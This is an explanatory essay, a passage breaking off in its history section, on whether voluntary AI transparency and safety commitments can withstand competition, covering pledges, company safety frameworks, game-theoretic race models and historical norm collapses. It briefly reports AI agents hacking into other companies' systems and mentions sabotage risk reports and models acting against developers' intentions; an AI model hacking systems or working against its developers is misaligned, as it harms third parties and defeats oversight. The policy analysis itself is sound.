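# Can voluntary norms on AI transparency and safety survive competition from less constrained developers?

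## What are the norms, and who is expected to keep them?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, have promised to publish what they know about a model, test it for dangerous abilities before release, and take care over who gets access to it. Hardly any of these promises began as legal requirements. The companies agreed to them, usually in public, after governments and researchers pressed them to. Such a practice is a voluntary norm, meaning that other people expect developers to follow it and developers mostly say they do, but no law requires it.

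In July 2023, seven American companies made a set of commitments to the White House. That September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy requiring it to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable. Dozens of organisations have since made similar promises. These companies compete with one another and with developers that fall short of the norms for publishing information, testing models or safeguarding releases. Whether the promises can survive that competition depends a good deal on who promised what and how they worded it.

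### Publishing, testing and guarding access

Under transparency norms, developers are expected to publish information about their AI systems. A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework applies to the whole company and sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers publish an incident report after something has gone wrong. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters report that the Hindustan Times cites in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

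When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 and explained why on the update page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which the policy required a written case about such risks. But it published a report anyway, because ruling this out with confidence had become harder and the judgement more subjective than it liked. Outsiders received an "external-facing" version, which contained only what Anthropic chose to disclose.

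Safety-testing norms concern what a developer finds out about a model before the public can use it. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model or try to get dangerous help from it. A safety framework then sets out what the developer will do in response to the results. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and first proposed such frameworks, compared twelve of them, including OpenAI's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical ability as "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It will not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards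 during development, regardless of its later plans for the model.

Many developers have also agreed to let outsiders test their models. Some have made pause commitments, promises to stop training a model or to withhold it if the safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. In the version of its commitment that METR compared, Meta said it would stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk.

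Access is less settled because two norms conflict. One is to guard access. A developer may stage a release, starting with a small group of users, or restrict a model or some of its abilities to approved users. Anthropic described a plan of this sort in October 2024. The general public would get the standard safeguards, but the company could loosen them for partners such as safety testers after checking how trustworthy each partner was and how beneficial its purpose was. The other norm is to release open weights, which means publishing the model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it.

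Defenders of wide access also treat it as something developers owe the public. In February 2026, representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi on the principle that AI's benefits should be widely shared, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. At the same summit, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced company pledges aimed at "democratizing AI access", in the words of IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*. Open weights serve that aim directly, since nobody needs the developer's permission to use or study the model.

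Releasing a model's weights removes the developer's means of guarding it. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers: access controls, real-time filters on prompts and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a quick response to newly found ways of evading the safeguards. All four depend on the model running on machines that the developer has some control over. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without these safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

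### Where the companies wrote their promises down

In Washington in July 2023, a group of AI companies agreed to eight commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to have internal and external testers red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on significant new models, study societal risks, and build systems that address large public problems. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

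Where the White House commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. Read literally, those clauses did not bind a company whose models matched its rivals' best but did not surpass them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the White House then changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

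Sixteen organisations went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds. The commitments define frontier AI to include models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so close followers are not exempt. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed domestic AI Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul ones. They included promises on red-teaming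 and on openness about what models can and cannot do.

In December 2025 METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies, all of which had agreed to the Seoul commitments, ten in May 2024 and Magic and Nvidia in February 2025. Their frameworks can therefore be checked against those commitments. Nine set capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and Nvidia covered only development, and Cohere covered neither. So half of the twelve had included both parts of the Seoul promise, on deployment and development, in their own rules. METR recorded only whether a condition was present, not whether it would constrain the company, and several companies have revised their frameworks since.

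The G7's Hiroshima process relies on reporting. It began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a code of conduct with eleven actions. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on those actions that covers incident reporting, among other topics (*Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). The first nineteen organisations to answer included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. More than fifty organisations pledged to use a simpler second version, which the OECD launched in May 2026 (OECD, 2026).

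Membership of this scheme is weak evidence about frontier developers. The OECD's public register also includes a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. In late November 2026 it listed no Chinese organisation and no report from the French developer Mistral, which had pledged one in May. Mistral may simply be late, since the OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reviewed the first cycle of reports and found them hard to compare.

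Two newer pledges date from 2026. At New Delhi the companies promised to advance understanding of how people use AI and to evaluate models in more languages and contexts, as Outlook Business described in *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Neither promise addresses dangerous abilities, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 does. Its signatories agree to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the arrangement. The accord establishes no common auditor or method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can still choose its own auditor and tests.

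| Commitment | Who signed, published or reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, later rounds | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI (September 2023); Apple (July 2024) | Wang and colleagues |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | AGORA |
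| The same, February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | MLex |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek | Carnegie Endowment |
| Companies' own safety frameworks, September 2023 to December 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | METR |
| Hiroshima reports, from 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many smaller organisations | OECD |
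| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | Frontier companies, with Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket | Outlook Business |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Hindustan Times |

### What "voluntary" means

A developer with its own framework writes the rules, judges whether it has kept them, and can revise them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy, which called for evaluations every three months. It found that the latest round had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and in the new version of the policy it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months.

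The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic volunteered the information. Still, the same company wrote the policy, judged whether it had complied, and revised the text. In April 2026 it loosened that arrangement slightly by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within its own governance structure, the power to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also keeps revising the policy. METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 in November 2026, the ninth version in a little over three years.

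Joint pledges give any single company less control over the wording, but companies still mostly judge their own compliance. On the day of the first White House commitments, the Associated Press observed that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023, carried by PBS). The OECD does not verify the reports it publishes. Wang and colleagues found no usable test of compliance in the White House text, so they wrote one, splitting the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators. Compliance with companies' own frameworks is also hard to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve of them and finds commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them.

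Not all of these norms are still voluntary. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though each company still writes its own.

### Three ways to depart from a norm

A developer departs from a norm when its practice falls short of it, whether or not the developer ever promised anything.

Some developers never adopt the norm. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither is listed as a Seoul signatory, so critics can argue that they should have a framework, but not that they broke the Seoul promise to publish one. DeepSeek did promise to carry out red-teaming when it signed the Chinese commitments.

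Other developers make commitments and then miss them without saying so. Ten months after the Seoul deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are borderline cases, since IBM has a summary of its existing practices and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Similarly, four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit of November 2023 to open their models to outside testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

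It is easy to spot when a company fails to publish a document it promised, but most other breaches are harder to detect because the companies seldom promised to publish proof of compliance. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence from eleven of the sixteen White House signatories that they protected model weights as agreed. The researchers acknowledge that this result cannot distinguish a company with poor security from one that keeps its security arrangements private.

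The remaining way is to rewrite the rule openly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about what competitors do. Anthropic's notes are consistent with this. Since version 3.1, its policy has stated that the company remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. Such a rewrite may not breach the Seoul commitments, because the signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they explained the change publicly. That right also applies to the paragraph containing the promise not to develop or deploy.

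### Who counts as less constrained

The Institute's index compares nine developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States; Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in China; and Mistral in France. Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia also build models and have their own frameworks.

A less constrained developer publishes less, tests less or has weaker safeguards on release than a given norm calls for. The term describes a developer's practices, regardless of nationality; the index's three failing grades went to one American, one Chinese and one French company. Developers are constrained to different degrees, and their order changes from norm to norm. Alibaba has no published framework, yet it received credit in the index for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Microsoft had a framework with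 conditions for halting both development and deployment, but its chief executive attended the signing of the 2026 accord and did not sign.

xAI is harder to place. METR found conditions for halting deployment in its framework, while the Institute's reviewers, working from evidence up to June 2026, found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The two assessments may describe different versions of the text, and they apply different tests: METR asked whether the framework contained such a condition, and the reviewers asked whether anything would follow from it.

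The label "less constrained" needs particular care when applied to access. A developer that publishes its weights with a thorough system card restricts access less than a rival that keeps its model behind a paid service, but it may also be more transparent. People who regard wide access as a duty would say the rival falls short.

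## Why would one developer's departure weaken another's restraint?

Testing a model before release takes time and staff that a developer could use to make the model more capable, and withholding a model means losing sales. A developer may accept both if its rivals do too. Once a rival stops, a developer that continues risks losing customers to it. Its restraint also does less to protect the public, who still face the risks of the rival's model.

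Whether that is reason enough to give up the restraint depends on what each developer stands to gain and lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gives a way to work this out.

### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep a norm or depart from it, without knowing what the other will do. Their payoffs reflect everything they care about, including profit and safety. If both keep the norm, each gets 3. If both depart, each gets 1. If only one departs, the one that keeps the norm gets 0, and the one that departs gets 4 in a prisoner's dilemma or 2 in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

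| A developer's payoff | Rival restrains itself | Rival departs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Depart, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Depart, in the assurance game | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. In both games, restraint is worth 3p on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, departing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Departing is therefore better by 1 whatever the value of p, so a developer gains by departing even if it is certain that its rival will restrain itself. Both depart and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained themselves.

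In the assurance game, departing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is worth 3p, so it is better when p is above one half and equal when p is exactly one half.

In the assurance game, a developer that thinks its rival is 70% likely to keep the norm expects a payoff of 2.1 from restraint and 1.7 from departing, so it restrains itself. Suppose the rival then drops some smaller promise, and the developer lowers its estimate to 40%. Restraint is now worth 1.2 and departing 1.4. The developer's costs and values haven't changed, but it now has reason to depart because it trusts its rival less.

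In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival's departure gives no such new reason to depart, because departing was already the better choice. If a norm survives there for a while, something other than the payoffs must be sustaining it. Whether a lone departer gets 4 or 2 therefore matters a lot in practice. Audits, published test results and private assurances can sustain a norm in the assurance game by raising p, but in the prisoner's dilemma they do nothing unless they also change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on lone departers would change them by reducing the 4 to a 2.

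Developers' incentives may well differ from one norm to another. A system card is cheap to publish, so a company gains little by being the only one to skip it. Holding back a leading model for six months could cost far more.

### The conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, state the general condition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company's payoff is a if both companies cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. If p is the probability that the other company cooperates, cooperating is rational when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Both games above are special cases, with a = 3, b = 0, d = 1, and c equal to 4 or 2.

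They drew five conditions for cooperation from this inequality. One is "high trust", meaning a high p. The other four concern the payoffs, and each lowers the trust a developer needs in order to cooperate. The table applies these four one at a time to the assurance game, where the required p starts at 50%.

| Condition | Change to the payoffs | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint pays 4 instead of 3 | 33% |
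| Low exposure | Restraint alone pays 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Departing alone pays 1 instead of 2 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Mutual departure pays 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% |

Adding half a point to the payoff of a developer that keeps the norm while its rival departs has the same effect as taking a full point from a developer that departs while its rival keeps it. A developer with little trust expects its rival to depart, so it gives more weight to its payoff in that case. Where trust has already fallen, protecting companies that keep the norm may therefore do more good than raising the rewards of cooperation they no longer expect.

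Askell and colleagues also argue that if one company visibly loses confidence in another, the other should lose confidence in return. They therefore see some value in forgiveness, which can stop a mistake or a misreading from setting off a spiral of distrust. Misreadings are likely because, as they acknowledge, cooperation comes in degrees and companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. For example, when a company rewrites its safety framework, some rivals will see a departure from its commitments, while others will see a clarification of them.

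### A race in which safety costs speed

The two games leave out how far ahead one developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds a model around that lead. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

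A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, in which case the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets 0.5s on average. Or the follower can make up for its weaker capability and win by cutting its own safety to just under s − 0.2, which gives it an average payoff of about s − 0.2. The follower does better by overtaking if s − 0.2 is greater than 0.5s, or equivalently if s is above 0.4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses 0.4.

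In general, overtaking is worthwhile when s − lead > s × (1 − enmity), which rearranges to s > lead ÷ enmity. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know one another's capabilities.

The path down to 0.4 shows how one team's cuts force another's. Both teams start at full safety. The follower would get 0.5 by losing, but it can get 0.79 by lowering its safety to 0.79 and winning. The leader then has to go slightly below 0.99 to get back in front. The two keep cutting in turn until the leader reaches 0.4. The follower stops there because it would have to go below 0.2 to win, and it can already expect 0.2 from losing. It still loses the race, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 60%.

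Halving the lead to 0.1 halves the leader's safety to 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 allows full safety. If the lead stays at 0.2, raising enmity to 1 lowers safety to 0.2, and reducing enmity to 0.25 raises safety to 0.8. The paper assumes all teams have the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's, because the follower decides whether to overtake. Even a leader that would be happy for another team to win still has to cut corners if the team behind it hates to lose. By the same reasoning, a careless developer far behind the frontier puts little pressure on the leader.

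Armstrong and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, extra teams always increase the danger. A third team would have to cut safety even more than the second to win, so only the gap between the top two matters, and that gap tends to shrink as more teams enter. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.3, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap from 0.1 to 0.05 and, at enmity 0.5, raises the average chance of disaster from 80% to 90%. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

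The paper's abstract states that the danger increases the more teams know about capabilities, which would be an argument against transparency, but its results are mixed. For two teams with the same ceiling and enmity, the paper's formulas give a 70% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The chance is 87% if each team knows only its own capability, and 80% if everyone knows everything. Total ignorance is always safest in this model, but it isn't possible for companies that can test their own AI systems. Once companies know their own capability, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the danger, depending on the ceiling and on enmity. The model also doesn't cover the disclosure of safety tests, because it only includes information about capability.

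### How departures spread through a group

Most AI norms have many more than two parties, and some will abandon them sooner than others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) described such groups by giving each member a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must make a choice before that member does the same. At the threshold, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

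Suppose five developers will each abandon the norm once a certain number of others have, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first developer departs unprompted, which is enough for the second to follow. Those two departures are enough for the third, and so on until all five have gone. If the second developer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still depart, but the other four would keep the norm because each needs at least two departures before following. The average threshold would rise only from 2 to 2.2, so someone who interviewed both groups about their commitment would find them much alike.

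The earlier payoffs also imply thresholds. A developer that plays the assurance game with each of four rivals is better off restraining itself if fewer than two of them have departed. It is indifferent after two departures and better off departing after three. In the prisoner's dilemma its threshold is 0, so it departs even if no rival has. A norm whose followers mostly see an assurance game could therefore survive one or two departures, provided that no developer in the group has a threshold low enough to continue the cascade.

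Few norms can rely on such gaps between thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the threshold model's outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds. The five developers show how an unrelated departure can restart a cascade. Suppose the cascade has stopped after one departure, and then the most loyal developer, with threshold 4, drops the norm for some other reason, such as a change of management. That makes two departures, so both developers with threshold 2 leave, and the last one follows.

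### When developers copy whoever earns more

Granovetter's model takes thresholds as given. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), careless behaviour instead spreads through the rewards it brings. Developers work through a series of rounds towards a large prize for whoever finishes first. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones skip the cost and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own.

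When the prize is close, it outweighs anything a developer can earn along the way, and the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. If unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones, everyone is better off all safe than all unsafe when the risk is above 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them is what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where developers would do better if all were safe, but imitation makes them all unsafe.

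A risk of 60% falls inside that zone. Each developer's payoff is its share of the prize per round of work. Two safe developers get 0.5 each. A lone unsafe developer wins the whole prize at 1.5 times the speed but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it averages 0.6. Two unsafe developers average 0.3 each, and a safe developer with an unsafe rival gets nothing. Being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so trusting the rival gives a developer no reason to stay safe. At a risk of 70%, the lone unsafe developer averages only 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get if both stayed safe. Trust can now support restraint, as in an assurance game, but a developer needs to be more than 80% confident that its rival will stay safe. The required confidence falls to 50% at the upper threshold, a risk of 78%.

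Han and colleagues also include developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. In a short race this doesn't help, because such a developer has lost the prize by the time it responds to its rival's first unsafe move. In a long race, where the earnings of each round matter more than the distant prize, both these developers and those that are always safe do well. Extra competitors make the short race less safe, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer who wins. The range of conditions in which safety spreads without outside help then disappears.

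Below the 33% threshold, the same model favours cutting corners, and its makers warn that regulation there could do harm. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else. The model also assumes that developers copy the highest earner, which is a crude account of how companies decide. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a 2026 study of a related race game, compares people with leading language models and finds that the language models go to extremes.

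Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and others have objected that a company that slows down may lose its position to a rival. The economist Gan (2026) tried to quantify the problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three companies that divide their computing power between research and other uses. They compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. If only one company adopts that limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than under a common rule.

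These figures illustrate a scenario. Gan took the 18 months from another group's worked example and adjusted the strength of the competition until racing companies chose the research effort he had assumed. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. It still gives a reason to expect that one company's restraint will achieve less than hoped, even if rivals respond with restraint of their own.

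Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the leader's safety falls to zero when its lead disappears, because a team can still win by cutting corners. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, as Gan acknowledges, and companies keep some of their research private.

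### Is it a race at all?

All these models assume that developers gain something by getting ahead of rivals, and most describe a race. Some researchers object to the word "race" and to its effect on people who believe they are in one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of an actual race from those of talking about one. They suggested that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or increase the risk of conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would favour collaboration.

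Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors that draws on their joint work. The article points out that China's main plan for AI never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. It also shows how opponents of a 2024 Californian bill on safety testing used the story, warning that the bill would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar case about American politics, citing Senator Ted Cruz's claim that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it instead of burdening developers with European-style rules.

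Other critics question how much winning is worth. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that "race" implies a finish line and a single winner. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites usage data from the coding tool Cursor showing that the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. If no lead lasts, being first is worth less, and the payoff for a developer that departs alone may be closer to 2 than to 4.

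Much of this criticism concerns the contest between two countries, while the norms at issue here bind companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the US–China race largely a fiction but says that companies, most of them American, are racing to AGI. Askell and colleagues argued that their analysis of competition also applies to a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but never reach an end point, if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They conceded that being first might not bring that advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's work and often overtake it.

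The charge that talk of a race is self-fulfilling is harder to answer, because the assurance game shows how it could be true. Two developers that each think the other 60% likely to keep a norm will both keep it. If a year of speeches about ruthless rivals lowers both estimates to 40%, both will depart, and the speeches will seem to have been right. In a prisoner's dilemma the same speeches would change nothing, since both developers would have departed anyway. So people who believe that restraint can survive have the most reason to be careful how they talk about competition. None of these models measures how much such talk has changed a developer's behaviour, and Han and colleagues say that theirs leaves out the effect of rhetoric.

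### Customers, staff, law and repeated dealings

The simple games also leave out most of the people a developer deals with. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't all race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the two games, those pressures would reduce the payoff for departing.

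Customers can punish an unsafe product only if they can recognise one, and few buyers of an AI model can judge its safety. Many of the people a model might harm never bought it. Competition for customers may still push some firms towards safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which several competing firms build products on one company's language model. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The company providing the model could still invest too little, because others captured part of the benefit. This finding is less encouraging for norms on frontier models, because model providers are the ones expected to follow those norms. Gan's model does not include customers in the companies' payoffs.

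A developer's employees have aims of their own. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only for profit, but call this an implausible worst case, since employees at technology companies have shown that they care about what their products do. They add that the assumption can become self-fulfilling if companies come to believe it of one another. The threat of liability also makes careless development less attractive, but a company can pay only what it has, so for a large enough disaster the expected penalty is much smaller than the harm.

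Developers have more reason to keep a norm when they deal with each other repeatedly, because a rival can respond to a departure later. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated with no known end, a developer that departs alone gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but if its rival then stops restraining itself, both get 1 instead of 3 in each later round. A developer that cares enough about the future will therefore keep the norm. Askell and colleagues conclude that one-round games make cooperation look harder than it is, though they warn that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a single round.

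In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they hold back without any outside rule, because each fears the disaster more than it values the lead. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, as in the assurance game.

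In this model, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits for safety knowledge or for its rival to catch up. So a less capable developer's haste isn't necessarily a reason for the leader to give up its restraint.

The threat of a response deters a firm from abandoning restraint only if its rivals can see that it has done so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint was harder to sustain when firms could hide new capabilities until release, and the longer the delay, the more a firm could gain by racing in secret. Armstrong and colleagues studied a single contest, in which information about rivals could make matters worse. When firms compete repeatedly, that information gives each a chance to respond to a departure before the other builds a large lead.

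## How have voluntary norms in other fields collapsed?

Voluntary norms can collapse even among rivals that deal with each other repeatedly, where the threat of retaliation should discourage violations. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. American distillers dropped a decades-old voluntary ban on broadcast advertising within months of one company's commercial. Subprime mortgage lenders turned down fewer applicants where new competitors arrived. Some AI companies fetch web pages without reading the file in which site owners ask crawlers to stay out. These four failures show who broke the norm first and what made others follow, but not how often norms fail.

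### The nuclear test moratorium

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure to do the same, according to the National Security Archive. The American and British leaders first agreed with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, to have scientists meet to discuss how to detect secret tests, which was hard to do for underground explosions. The United States held its last test before the moratorium on 30 October, and the moratorium began in November. Talks on a permanent ban then stalled over inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union feared inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its stock of usable weapons.

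France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and tested again over the following year, yet neither superpower resumed testing. France was only starting to build an arsenal, so its tests barely affected the balance between the superpowers.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded the first device on 1 September. An American official estimated that it had been preparing the logistics since the spring and had worked hard on weapon designs since 1958, according to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Khrushchev blamed the West, accusing it of threatening war over his proposals for Germany, according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall less than three weeks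 before the first explosion.

President Kennedy had promised to exhaust diplomacy before resuming underground tests, but he spent only a few days on it. On 3 September the United States and Britain proposed an immediate ban on tests that produce fallout. The Soviet negotiator in Geneva responded by reading out his government's earlier announcement, according to a chronology held by ICAAD. On 5 September Kennedy ordered tests "in the laboratory and underground, with no fallout". His *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961) cited continued Soviet testing as the reason and left the offer of a ban open until 9 September. The first American explosion came on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet one. Within days the Soviet Union had carried out its eleventh test, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

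Kennedy's first response was narrower than the Soviet breach, but the United States expanded its testing in 1962. According to an official history held by ICAAD, it began another series of nuclear tests in the Pacific that year and conducted three atmospheric tests in Nevada.

The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* describes how public alarm about fallout eventually pushed the governments back into negotiation. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but left underground tests legal. A binding rule against the tests that were easier to detect thus replaced a norm against all tests. France stayed outside the treaty too.

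### Spirits on television

In 1936 American distillers agreed through their trade association not to advertise their products on radio, and in 1948 they extended the ban to television. Beer and wine companies never accepted such a ban. By 1996 the distillers' ban had survived five years in which one spirits company, Allied Domecq, advertised a brandy on several Spanish-language channels (Los Angeles Times, 1996).

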